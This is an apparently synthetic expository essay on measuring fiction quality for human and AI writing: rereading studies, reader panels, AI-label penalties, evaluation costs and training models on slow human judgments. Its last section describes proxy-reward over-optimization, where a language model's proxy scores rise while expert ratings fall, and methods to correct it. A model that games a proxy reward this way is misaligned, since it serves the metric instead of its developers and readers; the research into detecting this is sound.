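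In any retest, people may remember their earlier answers, which can hide a real gain. Readers may also expect the same questions and read with those in mind. Kuijpers and Hakemulder found no difference in appreciation between students who reread Borges at once and those who waited a week, and dropped the delay from their later experiments. Yet the average gain in their table is 0.30 for immediate rereading and −0.14 after a week. A rough calculation from the published spreads gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.8 for the difference between the two gains. Some of the immediate gain may therefore come from answering twice in one sitting, or from an understanding that fades within days.

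To isolate the effect of rereading, the evaluator can add a control group that rates the text again without rereading it. Alternatively, some people can read the text once and others twice before giving their only rating. They have no earlier answer to remember, but with the same assumptions as before, comparing two texts this way takes four groups of about 785 people, or 3,140 in total, instead of 470.

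**Ceiling effects** occur when a text starts so high on the scale that its rating can hardly rise. Sonnet 27 started at 3.88 out of 5 and gained 0.04 on rereading, while sonnet 66 started at 2.76 and gained 0.36. Sonnet 27 may have gained less because it had less room to rise, though Xue and colleagues point out that sonnet 66 also has longer and rarer words. A scale with more levels helps, as does asking readers after each reading which of two texts they prefer. Evaluators can also choose texts that start at similar levels by using other people's ratings. Using the participants' own first ratings would be a mistake, because unusually high or low ratings tend to move back towards the average by chance.

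### A test for human and AI prose

No published experiment appears to compare how much human and AI prose gain from rereading. The closest work is on pictures. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, found that people did not like abstract paintings more after repeated exposure, and found them less moving after three repetitions. Smith also tested repeated viewing of AI-generated art, but mainly to see whether people would take it for human work. Repeated viewing made them more likely to do so in one study, but not in a larger replication.

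The experiment is worth running with prose because AI writing often does well on a first reading. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers found the AI story more enjoyable than the human one in 67% of comparisons. Among participants given a definition of kitsch based on fluency, those who judged the AI story kitschier preferred it 80% of the time. If such stories resemble Kinkade's paintings, their advantage should shrink when readers reread them.

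In a suitable experiment, experienced writers and a current model would each write complete stories of about 2,000 words from the same prompts. Each participant would read one human story and one AI story from different prompts, in random order and without labels, and rate each story's quality and their own enjoyment and comprehension. Two weeks later, most participants would reread both stories and rate them again, while the rest would rate them again without rereading. The evaluator would analyze the ratings of expert and general readers separately.

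The earlier figure of 235 readers applies to two particular stories. A conclusion about human and AI writing in general requires many stories, as with win rates. If average gains vary between stories with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, an experiment with 40 stories from each source needs about 390 people who reread both of their assigned stories. The evaluator should recruit more, since some won't return.

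Readers' guesses about authorship complicate rereading studies. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants who were told nothing about the authors rated poems they thought were human-written 0.89 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than poems they attributed to AI. A second reading gives people another chance to spot signs of AI, so an AI story's rating might fall because readers become suspicious, not because the prose is less rewarding the second time. Asking about authorship after the first reading would encourage this suspicion. It is better to ask at the end, and to ask a separate group after one reading, to see whether guesses change.

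Even if a second reading clearly raises the ratings of some texts more than others, it might not change which texts people prefer. In *Beauty Is Human*, the unlabeled AI poems averaged 5.30 and the human ones 4.18. If the human poems gained 0.3 points more on a second reading, the AI poems would still be ahead by about 0.8.

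## Following a panel of readers for weeks

A reader panel is a fixed group of readers that an evaluator follows for weeks or months. The evaluator can see how often people reading at home put a book down and never open it again. A rereading experiment can't show this, because participants return to the text when the evaluator asks them to.

### Running a panel

Recruiting readers for a panel that lasts weeks is harder than recruiting them for a test with short passages. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025), who has run blind tests of short fiction by established authors and AI, says he could not get enough people to read eight novellas of 20,000 words. People who volunteer for a long panel probably read more than most, so the evaluator should ask how many books they read and how often they read the genre. It also helps to recruit more people than the analysis needs, because some will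 never start.

The evaluator then assigns the works, ideally by asking readers which genres they like and drawing each person's book at random from those. If readers chose for themselves, a romance might do better than a war novel only because romance fans picked it. But a book drawn from all genres might bore someone who would never have bought it. The covers and descriptions should be equally plain, since they affect what readers expect.

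People should read at their own pace, because a schedule of one chapter a day would hide the difference between a book they race through and one they put aside. Ebook software can record which page is open, but not whether someone is reading it.

The questions should be short, and most should come at fixed places in the text, because a question sent to everyone on day ten reaches some people after the ending and others in chapter two. The evaluator might ask at the end of each quarter of the book how much the reader is enjoying it, then ask for a final opinion a month after the reader finishes or stops. Frequent questions may themselves keep people reading, so it's worth sending a random part of the panel no questions until the end.

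When a reader has made no progress for about two weeks, the evaluator should check whether they have given up or stopped for an unrelated reason, such as losing their phone. As with any long work, readers who have given up should explain why and rate what they read, and nobody's pay should depend on finishing.

### Completion rate and the other measures

The completion rate is the share of people who finish a work among those who start it, and it depends partly on length. If 2% of the remaining readers quit during each chapter, about 67% will finish a book of 20 chapters and 45% will finish one of 40. Evaluators should therefore compare completion rates between works of similar length.

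Some people will still be reading when the study closes. Suppose that 100 people start a book in two parts and 20 give up during the first part. Of the other 80, ten have only just begun the second part when the study ends, 14 have given up during it and 56 have finished. Counting the ten as failures gives a completion rate of 56%. Statisticians usually estimate the rate for each part from the people whose outcome they know, and multiply:

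$$S = \prod_j \left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right) = \left(1 - \frac{20}{100}\right)\left(1 - \frac{14}{70}\right) = 0.64$$

Here $d_j$ is the number who gave up during part $j$, and $n_j$ is the number who gave up during it or completed it. The estimate assumes that the ten slow readers would give up at the same rate as everyone else. They may well be less keen, so 64% is probably a little high.

Reading speed can mean words per minute or days per book. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours for a novel of 90,000 words, whether they read it on one flight or over nine days at 40 minutes a day. Days per book is the better measure of how much readers want to return to a book. However, it usually covers only readers who finish, so a dull book can appear to be a fast read if its slow readers have all given up.

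Satisfaction is how much readers enjoyed the work, and recommendation is whether they would suggest it to a friend. Market researchers often turn recommendation answers into a net promoter score. In the standard version, people rate how likely they are to recommend something from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less, so it ranges from −100 to +100. If 60% of a book's readers answer 9 or 10 and 20% answer 6 or less, the book scores 40.

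### Jellybooks

Andrew Rhomberg, founder of the London company Jellybooks, told Publishers Weekly in 2025 that it had run such panels for publishers for more than ten years, with 300 to 1,000 readers in each. Jellybooks' brochure for publishers, *Reader Analytics & Audience Insights*, describes the procedure. Readers signed up through email or social media, picked a book and received a free ebook instead of money. The ebook recorded their reading but sent the data only when they clicked a button at the end of a chapter.

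The company measured the completion rate and the number of days the median finisher took, which it called velocity. It asked finishers how much they had enjoyed the book, whether they would recommend it and whether the cover suited it. Jellybooks' *Completion Rate* interprets the results as follows:

| Completion rate | Company's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Weak engagement |
| 25–50% | Good, and typical of most books |
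| 50–75% | Very good |
| Above 75% | Exceptional, with fewer than 5% of books at this level |

For most books, then, at least half of the people who started did not finish. The company's way of counting could make the completion rate too high or too low. It left out anyone who never sent data, including people who gave up in the first chapter without clicking the button, which raises the rate. It also counted people as having stopped if they clicked at first, then forgot about the button and read to the end, which lowers the rate.

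According to the brochure, a book deserved a major marketing campaign only if it had a completion rate of at least 60%, a satisfaction score above 50 and a recommendation score above 40. The median reader who finished the book also had to do so in less than a week for a romance, two weeks for a thriller, or three weeks for a historical or highbrow literary novel.

The brochure calls a difference of 10 points in completion and 20 in recommendation "highly significant" with 100 to 300 active readers per book, which is too optimistic at the lower end. If the true completion rates are 40% and 50%, the 95% margin for the difference is about 14 points with 100 readers per book and 8 points with 300. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 385 readers per book. Recommendation scores are less precise because only finishers answer. If 120 of 300 readers finish each book, the margin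 for a difference in recommendation is around 20 points.

Jellybooks also says its results were highly predictive of fiction sales. This is a company's claim about its own product, and neither document gives figures to support it. A correlation with sales could also be partly self-fulfilling, because publishers used the tests to decide which books got the largest marketing budgets.

The company closed the service at the end of 2024. Rhomberg said this was because results took four to eight weeks, which was too slow for most marketing campaigns, and because making people read faster would make the reading unnatural. Jellybooks offered a first assessment after two or three weeks, but at that point most of the information about the ending comes from the fastest readers, who probably like the book more than the rest of the panel.

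### How dropout can reverse a result

Suppose that 100 people start each of two books. Thirty finish book A and rate it 9 on average, while 70 finish book B and rate it 8. A satisfaction score like Jellybooks', which covers only finishers, favors A. If everyone who stopped would have given either book a 3, the averages for all starters are

$$\text{A: } \frac{30 \times 9 + 70 \times 3}{100} = 4.8 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{70 \times 8 + 30 \times 3}{100} = 6.5$$

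B now leads by 1.7 points. By the earlier calculation for abandoned novels, A leads only if the people who stopped would have given both books more than 7.25.

However, the missing ratings may differ between the books. Perhaps those who dropped A admired it but found it too demanding, and would have given it a 6, while those who dropped B hated it and would have given it a 2. A would then lead by 6.9 to 6.2. With no information about the people who stopped, A's average could lie anywhere from 3.4 to 9.7 on a ten-point scale, and B's anywhere from 5.9 to 8.6, so more ratings from finishers would not settle which book has the higher average.

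Random assignment makes the two groups of starters comparable, but the 30 people who finished A may still be much more patient than the 70 who finished B. The evaluator therefore needs ratings from people who stopped, and those who answer a single email may be the most annoyed. It is better to choose 20 at random from the 70 who stopped reading A and contact them repeatedly than to email all 70 once and hear from whichever 20 feel like replying.

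### A diary study of AI stories at home

For *More-than-Human Storytelling* (2025), Fabre, Seaborn and colleagues ran a diary study, in which people regularly record their reactions while they use something. Twenty-eight Japanese adults, 17 under 35 and 11 over 64, spent about five minutes a day for two weeks with Makoto, an AI narrator that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Makoto asked about last night's dream and told a two- or three-minute story. Participants could request a new story, continue an old one or hear one again. They then answered a question aloud, about the story on one day and about Makoto on the next.

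The diaries show opinions moving in both directions, which a single rating on day 2 would have missed. One participant praised a continuing story on day 2 but complained by day 4 that its development had slowed. The participant started a new story the next day and liked it, but was dissatisfied again on day 12. Another stopped having any feelings about the narrator after using it every day. A third found the scenes easier to picture after getting used to Makoto's way of talking.

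Participants also noticed that Makoto kept steering stories towards happy endings. One had asked for a sad story and received a cheerful one. Like repetition across a set of stories, this habit is easier to notice after several days than after one story.

The study is much weaker evidence about whether people wanted to keep listening. The team collected 392 entries, exactly one per person per day, but it paid the participants and reminded anyone who missed a session. Five of the 33 people it recruited dropped out, most of them before the study began. The study also had no human storyteller for comparison, and participants gave their opinions of Makoto to Makoto, which may have made them polite.

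### Asking again when something happens

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to collect feedback on chatbots over time that interrupts people less than a diary does. A browser extension called BITE prompts people to rate a conversation after they discuss a subject such as travel, shopping or homework with a chatbot. When it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation for a trip they discussed, it prompts them to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Browsing data stays on the person's computer unless they agree to share it.

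Eight people tried BITE for two weeks, producing 182 conversations and 71 follow-up ratings. Opinions changed most on trust and relevance, and most changes in trust were downward ($p = 0.045$). But people rated six qualities, and even if nothing had changed, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time. The trial shows that the method can work, but it provides little evidence of how often people change their minds, and it did not involve fiction.

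Researchers could borrow the idea of linking questions to events when they follow a panel of readers. When a reader starts another book by the same writer, for example, the software could send them a question about what they now think of the first one.

### Why it is hard to hide the author for weeks

Over several weeks, readers may find out who wrote a book, and an AI label alone lowers ratings. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants in total. According to the University of Michigan's announcement of the research, the label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%.

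*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the team tried to remove the effect. In five experiments, the researchers varied the writing, including its point of view, its emotional tone and whether the characters were people, animals or robots. In one, they asked some participants to judge the text as art and others to judge its coherence and logic. In five more, they described AI as capable or gave it a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced the effect. The best explanation for the lower ratings was that participants saw the text as less authentic.

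These experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since. *Bot or not*, a 2026 Villanova study by Sears and Weisberg, found a smaller effect of the label, about 3%, according to Il Foglio.

Readers of one short story rarely work out from the text alone whether a person or an AI wrote it. In two further Villanova experiments, 905 people read a human story and an AI story and guessed who had written each. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) mentions only the lower figure. If random guessing would give 50%, a result of 39% from several hundred people suggests that they could tell the stories apart but often mixed up the authors. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, while people who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

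Over several weeks, panel readers have many more opportunities to find out whether AI wrote a text. They can search for the title, ask a friend or paste a chapter into an AI detector. In *TURING* (2026), a study of how well people identify AI text, practice improved accuracy by only 0.1% to 0.2%, but two automatic detectors reached 88%. Software is probably a bigger threat to blinding than readers' experience, though some of the experts in *Art or Artifice?* learned to recognize the machine stories after reading several.

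When readers gradually discover that a novel was written by AI, the drop in their ratings can look like a loss of interest. Suppose that the novel has an average rating of 7 and that readers who learn the truth lower their rating by 6.2%, or about 0.43 points. If the share of the panel that knows rises from 10% in the first week to 50% in the sixth, the average falls by about 0.17 points, even if nobody likes the prose any less. The real drop could be larger or smaller, because people in the label experiments did not discover the author halfway through a book.

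If the works are unpublished and carry invented author names, readers can't find out who wrote them by searching. At the end, the evaluator should ask readers who they think wrote the book, how sure they are and whether they checked. The evaluator should not exclude everyone who guessed correctly, because readers who disliked an AI novel may be more likely to attribute it to AI, and excluding them could make the novel look better than it is.

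Labeling every book honestly avoids the problem of readers discovering who wrote it, but the labels could then affect how readers rate AI and human books. That effect may also change over time, because people poorly remember whether content came from a person or AI, as Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) found in *Who—or What—Told You?*. Honest labels work better if all the books have the same kind of author, as on AutoFiction.

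Labeling a story as AI-written may affect what readers say about it more than what they do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the first part of a story by GPT-4. Half believed that the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and half knew that AI had. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, but it made no clear difference to how long people spent reading or how much money or work they would offer to read the ending. Even among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing, those who saw the AI label did not offer significantly less for the ending.

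This is a good reason for panels to record behavior as well as opinions. But the story was under 1,000 words, and a label might matter more when someone is deciding whether to start a novel. Reading time can also hide differences in attention. People who saw the AI label spent about as long on the story as other readers but were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who said a particular line.

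### Holding attention and being worth the time

A chapter that ends with a knock at the door makes people read the next one, whether or not they will be glad they did. Completion and speed measure this pull, while satisfaction, recommendation and later opinions come closer to measuring what readers value. Jellybooks' brochure uses gaps between the measures to diagnose books, but the same gaps often have other explanations:

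| Result | Jellybooks' diagnosis | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few finish, but finishers love the book | Too literary | Finishers were already fans of the genre |
| Most finish, but few recommend it and many criticize the ending | Poor ending | The ending is good but upsetting |
| Most finish, but satisfaction and recommendation differ widely | Guilty pleasure | Readers know nobody else who would like the subject |
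| Few finish, and those who do read slowly | Lack of suspense | The cover attracted the wrong readers |

Comments from readers who stopped can help distinguish between these explanations. The brochure's advice for a book that lacks suspense is to "bury in backlist, drop author", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one panel.

Long use of AI fiction is also ambiguous evidence that readers like it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that over a third involved some form of fiction. A small number of heavy users produced much of it, including "infinite story demanders", who kept requesting and revising versions of similar stories over long periods. The logs alone don't show whether these users loved the stories or kept asking because no version was quite right.

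Holloway, in *News Summary*, describes a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. In the Villanova study, by contrast, AI stories received high ratings. But sales also depend on advertising, covers and the author's existing readers, so the lower sales do not show that people liked the AI books less after reading them.

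To measure lasting value, the evaluator can ask each reader, a month after they finish or stop, whether they are glad they read the book and what they remember. Jellybooks asked finishers whether they wanted another book by the same author, and it is useful to ask this again after a month.

An evaluator can combine completion and later satisfaction by counting how many of the people who started a book are glad a month later that they read it. Suppose 80 of 100 people finish a thriller and 40% of those finishers are glad, while 45 of 100 finish a quieter novel and 80% of those finishers are glad. The thriller has satisfied 32 of its 100 starters and the quieter novel 36, although far more people finished the thriller. People who stopped reading can be glad too, so the evaluator should add those who say they are to each book's total.

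Questions asked long after people finish a book need a large panel. If 300 people start a book, 40% finish it and 70% of the finishers answer a month later, only 84 answers remain. The 95% margin of error on the share who are glad they read it is then about 11 percentage points.

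## Working out cost and waiting time

An evaluator can estimate the price of any of these protocols before recruiting anyone. If a response is one reader's completed judgment, $n$ usable responses cost

$$C = \frac{n\,(t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{judge}})\,w}{u} + F$$

Here $t_{\text{read}}$ and $t_{\text{judge}}$ are the hours spent reading and judging for one response, $w$ is hourly pay including any platform fee, $u$ is the share of responses that are usable, and $F$ is the fixed cost of recruitment and training.

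For example, in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), 15 avid readers compared human and AI translations of 15 novel openings, each about 7,600 words long. They read one whole version and then the other, and chose the one they would rather continue. At least a day later, they compared the versions again in chunks of about 300 words, highlighting good and poor phrases and explaining each choice.

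Two people read each book, for a total of 30 readings. At about four hours each and $27.50 an hour, these cost $3,300, and bonuses and platform fees brought the total to about $4,000. The team replaced two readers for reading too fast and writing thin comments, so $u$ was 15/17, or 88%. At 240 words a minute, reading both versions twice takes 2.1 hours, which leaves 1.9 hours for the questionnaires and about 26 chunk comparisons. A budget based on reading time alone would therefore have covered only about half of the hourly pay.

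Fixed costs matter most in small studies. An hour of training for ten experts at $75 an hour adds $7.50 to the cost of each response in a set of 100, but 75 cents in a set of 1,000. Building software can cost much more. *StoryAlign* (2026), which collected story ratings from people with English degrees, reports a total cost of about $10,000, including developing and maintaining its own rating platform.

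### Reading speed and judging time

Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English fiction at an average of 260 words a minute and non-fiction at 238, well below the often-quoted 300. The calculations below use 240, which leaves some room for slower readers. At that rate, an 80,000-word novel takes 5.6 hours.

Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute, so an 80,000-word novel takes them between 4.2 and 6.7 hours. If everyone receives the same fee, the fastest of these readers earn 60% more per hour than the slowest, which gives people a reason to skim.

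Evaluators can also use reading speed to identify responses that are too fast to be genuine. The 30-second minimum that Chakrabarty and colleagues planned for a comparison is too lax. Two full-length excerpts contain 900 words, so someone could pass at 1,800 words a minute. Even at 320 words a minute, reading both takes 2.8 minutes. A two-minute minimum would catch many more skimmers, though the evaluator should read their written reasons before excluding them.

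There is less evidence on how long judging takes. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), people took a median of 82 seconds to assess one piece of feedback on a story and add a comment of about ten words. *SRS-Stories* (2025) allowed 45 minutes to read and rate 11 short stories, or about four minutes each. One of the 11 had been deliberately damaged as an attention check, so about a tenth of the paid work went to quality control.

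In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, participants also got faster with practice, without any drift in their ratings. A text comparison took 79 seconds on average, and they conclude that sessions of up to an hour are workable. But 21 text comparisons at that speed take only about 28 minutes, and stories are more tiring than chatbot replies.

### What readers earn

The recruitment platform Prolific recommends paying general readers at least $12 an hour and requires at least $8 (*What is your pricing?*). It adds a fee of 33.3% for universities and non-profits and 42.9% for companies. Broukhim and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and Chakrabarty and colleagues paid about $15, or $20 with the university fee. Prolific charges nothing for people who withdraw or run out of time, so $u$ needs to cover only completed responses that the evaluator can't use.

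Experts cost several times as much. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their trained writers $75 for ten quality comparisons, which is about $78 an hour if comparing two excerpts takes just under six minutes. Mercor's job listing *Writing Expert* offers a similar $75 to $100 an hour to award-winning writers and editors who evaluate writing for AI companies. Ordinary editorial work pays slightly less. The Editorial Freelancers Association's *2026 Rate Chart* (2026), which is based on a survey, gives a median rate of $52.50 to $70 an hour for developmental editing of fiction, which deals with matters such as plot and structure.

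### The cost of one response

The table below uses rates of $20 an hour for general readers and $75 an hour for experts. The assumed share of usable responses is 90% when the work takes one session and 80% when people have to return or take part for weeks. About 9% of the text readers in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues failed the attention check, and five of the 33 people recruited for the diary study of AI stories dropped out.

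The judging times are estimates. They allow two minutes for a choice with a short reason, ten for a rubric with comments, and 15 for two sets, including a line of notes on each story. Rereading gets three minutes after each reading, and the novel gets 30 minutes spread over the whole study. Each of the 50 readers works an hour a day. The table leaves out fixed costs.

| Case | Reading | Judging | Cost, general reader | Cost, expert | Shortest delay | Responses from 50 readers in a week |
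|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 450-word excerpts | 0.06 hours (under 4 minutes) | 2 minutes | $2.13 | $7.99 | Same day | 3,300 |
| Rubric score for a 1,000-word story | 0.07 hours (4 minutes) | 10 minutes | $5.25 | $19.68 | Same day | 1,300 |
| Two sets of five 1,000-word stories | 0.69 hours (42 minutes) | 15 minutes | $21 | $79 | Same day | 330 |
| A 2,000-word story read twice | 0.28 hours (17 minutes) | 6 minutes | $9.44 | $35 | 2 weeks | 740 |
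| An 80,000-word novel read by a panel | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes | $151 | $568 | 4 weeks | 10 |

The weekly figures are upper limits, since each reader would have to judge about 73 pairs of excerpts a week to reach the first figure. The figures for rereading and the panel are averages over a long study whose first week produces no complete responses. The novel's figure assumes that 40 of the 50 readers give usable answers over four weeks.

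Market rates support the estimate for the novel. At the association's median rates, a beta reader would charge $400 to $640 to read an 80,000-word draft and give general reactions. A formal manuscript assessment would cost $1,200 to $1,440.

The estimate for rubric scores is less certain. *RAVEL* (2026) paid $10 for scoring nine AI-written texts, or $1.11 per text. Its 36 readers, most of them graduate students, agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71. Scores can be reliable even when pay is low, so an evaluator should run a pilot before paying the top rate.

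A panel is much cheaper if people would read the book anyway, as with Jellybooks' unpaid readers. *FABLES* (2024), a study of AI-written book summaries, hired people who had already read the books because it considered it infeasible to pay people to read whole books for the study. It covered 26 books for $5,200, or $200 per book. Hiring past readers sets $t_{\text{read}}$ to zero, but it works only for books already in circulation.

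### The cost of a reliable result

Cheap responses can still be expensive in total if the evaluator needs dozens of them, so the next table multiplies the cost of a response by the number needed. For single texts, that is the number needed to reach a reliability of 0.8. The other rows use the sample sizes calculated earlier for sets, rereading and panels.

| Result | Readers | Cost per response | Responses needed | Total |
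|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two excerpts is better | Experts | $7.99 | 6 | $48 |
| Overall quality of one story | Experts | $19.68 | 4 | $79 |
| Which of two excerpts is better | General | $2.13 | 46 | $98 |
| Overall quality of one story | General | $5.25 | 35 | $184 |
| Difference in variety between two sources, to within half a point | General | $21 | 90 | $1,900 |
| Difference of 0.3 points in rereading gain between two texts | General | $9.44 | 470 | $4,400 |
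| Difference of 10 points in completion rate between two novels | General | $151 | 770 | $117,000 |

Experts cost more per response than general readers but less per reliable result. The figures for excerpts use kappa as the reliability of one reader, which is a reasonable approximation for a choice between two options. When the AI excerpts came from prompted models, kappa for quality was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. With fine-tuned models, it was 0.67 among experts and 0.12 among general readers, and a reliable result would cost about $16 from experts and $64 from general readers.

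The story rows are based on ratings of student stories, so published fiction would need more readers. The saving from using experts doesn't help a publisher who wants to know what the public likes.

One rereading response costs less than half as much as one comparison of two sets. But a reliable result from rereading costs more than twice as much as one from comparing sets, because rereading gains are small and noisy and take more responses to measure.

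More reading time per response does not guarantee more agreement. In the translation study, the two readers of each book preferred the same version in six of 15 cases (40%, 95% interval 16% to 68%) after reading the full excerpts, compared with 64% of the short chunks. Fifteen cases are too few to show that agreement is lower for long excerpts. After the full excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance.

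The chunks gave a clearer result, with 522 of 772 choices favoring the human translation. Dividing the whole budget by the number of judgments gives $133 for each full comparison and about $5 for each chunk. However, the chunk judgments cover only 15 books, and the share favoring the AI translation ranged from 4% to 88% across books. Adding books would improve the estimate more than adding chunks, but Ferstler and colleagues stopped at 15 because of the cost.

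### Which delays money can shorten

Paying for more readers shortens any delay caused by having too few. At the times in the first table, 50 people working an hour a day need about five days to produce 1,000 usable rubric scores. With 500 people, it takes about half a day. The total pay is the same, but recruiting and training the extra people adds to the cost.

Higher pay can also speed up recruitment, but this works only up to a point with experts, because there are few of them. Administrative rules can shrink the pool further. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited only trained writers living in the United States, partly because their university could not pay people abroad who lacked American tax numbers.

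Hiring more readers does little to shorten a rereading study, because each reader still has to wait between readings. If the wait is two weeks, collecting 1,000 usable responses takes about 19 days with 50 readers and more than 14 days with 500. Paying readers to come back sooner would defeat the purpose of the wait.

It is just as hard to shorten natural reading time by spending more money, which is why Jellybooks' panels took four to eight weeks. Asking readers later whether they are glad they read the book adds another month.

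If a new group of readers starts every week, a rereading study with a two-week gap produces results every week after the first two. Each result still describes texts that readers first saw two weeks earlier, so it can't help with a decision about new texts that is due in less than two weeks.

### Choosing a protocol by purpose

The best choice is usually the cheapest protocol that can detect the fault in question and finish before the decision.

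Routine checks, such as whether last week's change to a model damaged its prose, call for short excerpts and a few experts. Having three experts judge each of 100 new pairs costs about $2,400. Under the earlier assumptions about how much win rates vary, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, or more if the same few experts cast all the votes.

Releases are compared less often, which justifies the expense of having experts read complete stories. If three experts read two sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, the comparison costs about $7,100, and ten experts can finish it in under two weeks. Unlike excerpts, the sets can reveal repeated plots and weak endings. To train a model directly on scores, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used on the order of 100,000 scores for 1,000-word stories, with a language model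 standing in for the expert. At the rates above, human experts would charge about $2 million for that many scores.

Rereading and panels are best suited to validating a cheaper measure, because no release has to wait for the results. The evaluator scores each work on both measures and checks whether the same works do well. This takes many works, because even with 40, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.74.

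Even a small validation study can be worth its cost. Ferstler and colleagues also scored the translations with three automatic metrics, one of which used a language model as the judge. All three metrics rated the AI translations higher, while the readers preferred the human ones. For about $4,000, the team learned that a developer who relied on those metrics would have picked the version that readers liked less.

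## Using slow judgments to train a language model

Reinforcement learning uses judgments far faster than slow protocols can produce them. In Ye and Benton's short-story experiment, the model wrote eight stories for each of eight prompts at every training step, and all 64 needed a score. The training algorithm compares each story's score with the average for its prompt, then makes the model more likely to write stories like those above the average and less likely to write stories like those below it. At 64 scores a step, 100,000 scores cover about 1,560 steps.

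At the rates calculated earlier, 50 readers working an hour a day would need about a year and a half to produce 100,000 rubric scores for short stories, or about 190 years for novels. Hiring more readers solves only part of the problem, because the model changes at every training step and readers then have to score its new stories. If each score depends on a second reading two weeks after the first, 1,560 steps take 60 years, no matter how many readers there are.

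Developers therefore train on a proxy reward, a score that is quick to obtain and stands in for the slow judgment they want. The main danger is over-optimization, or training so far on the proxy that its scores keep rising while ratings from the slow judgment fall. Suppose a proxy gives slightly too much credit for metaphors. This does little harm at first, because stories with more metaphors may also be livelier. But if the model learns to put a metaphor in every sentence, its proxy score rises even though readers stop reading the story.

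### Correcting a proxy during training

Ye and Benton tested whether a small number of expert judgments can keep a proxy useful. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write 1,000-word stories on 500 suggested topics. The same model, with different instructions, served as the proxy and graded the stories. The expert read only a fraction of them, wrote a critique of each and gave it a score from 0 to 100. The procedure is a loop:

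1. The current model writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores a sample.
2. The researchers use this feedback to bring the proxy's grading closer to the expert's.
3. The model trains on the proxy's scores for a fixed number of steps.
4. The expert scores about 100 fresh stories. If the average has held up, training continues with the same proxy. If it has clearly fallen, the researchers stop and return to the first step.

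In one version, the researchers changed only the proxy's instructions. A strong language model studied ten stories with the expert's and the proxy's grades, then wrote a rubric to help the proxy match the expert. The researchers generated 20 rubrics and kept the three that produced grades closest to the expert's on 800 stories. Between checks, the model being trained went through 50 training steps and wrote 3,200 stories. The proxy graded each of them six times, while the expert read only 100.

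To compare rubrics, the researchers measured whether the proxy and the expert placed the same stories above the average for their prompt, since training depends only on these differences. For a small training step, the expected change in the expert's average score is roughly

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{expert}} \times A_{\text{proxy}}]$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for a story, and $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is how far the proxy's score for that story is above the average for its prompt. If the expert and the proxy tend to favor the same stories, the product is positive on average and the expert's score should rise.

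This formula nearly always predicted improvement, even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that faults such as incoherence or excessive length can make the score collapse, which a formula for small steps wouldn't predict. Agreement between the graders is therefore a sensible basis for choosing between proxies, but it can't replace asking the expert again.

In the other version, the researchers fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. They updated it every 500 or 800 steps without waiting for a check to fail.

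### How much of the gain the proxies recovered

The researchers first trained the model directly on the expert's scores, which raised its average by 39 points. They then measured what share of this gain each cheaper method recovered:

| Reward used in training | Expert scores needed | Share of the gain | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own scores | On the order of 100,000 | 100% by definition | 39 |
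| Proxy without correction | Only for checks | 8% | 3 |
| Proxy with rubrics | About 50 times fewer | Up to 35% | 14 |
| Fine-tuned proxy, smaller samples | Up to 20 times fewer | About 80% | 31 |
| Fine-tuned proxy, largest sample | 3 times fewer | 100% | 39 |

The rubric version used about 3,000 expert scores, which implies that direct training used about 150,000. The fine-tuned proxy that required the fewest expert scores would then have needed about 7,500, which would cost roughly $150,000 at the earlier rate for human experts.

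Almost all of the improvement from rubrics came in the first round. After the model had trained against one rubric, a new rubric did little to restore the proxy's agreement with the expert. Fine-tuning worked better but needed a large first batch of gradings. Fine-tuning on only a few gradings made the proxy agree less with the expert than before.

The most useful result for slow protocols is that an expert's critiques trained a better proxy than the expert's scores did. A proxy trained only on the scores led to over-optimization within 200 steps in every round, even though it had as much data as the largest fine-tuned version. A proxy trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both. In a critique, the expert explains which features earned or lost approval, and a score alone doesn't include that information. Evaluators who already ask experts for written reasons should therefore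 keep those reasons for training.

The critiques also need to be recent. A new model trained from the beginning with proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain. The first-round proxy, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, didn't work as well. Sending the expert stories on which the proxy was inconsistent, or disagreed most with the expert, was no more useful for the rubrics than sending random ones.

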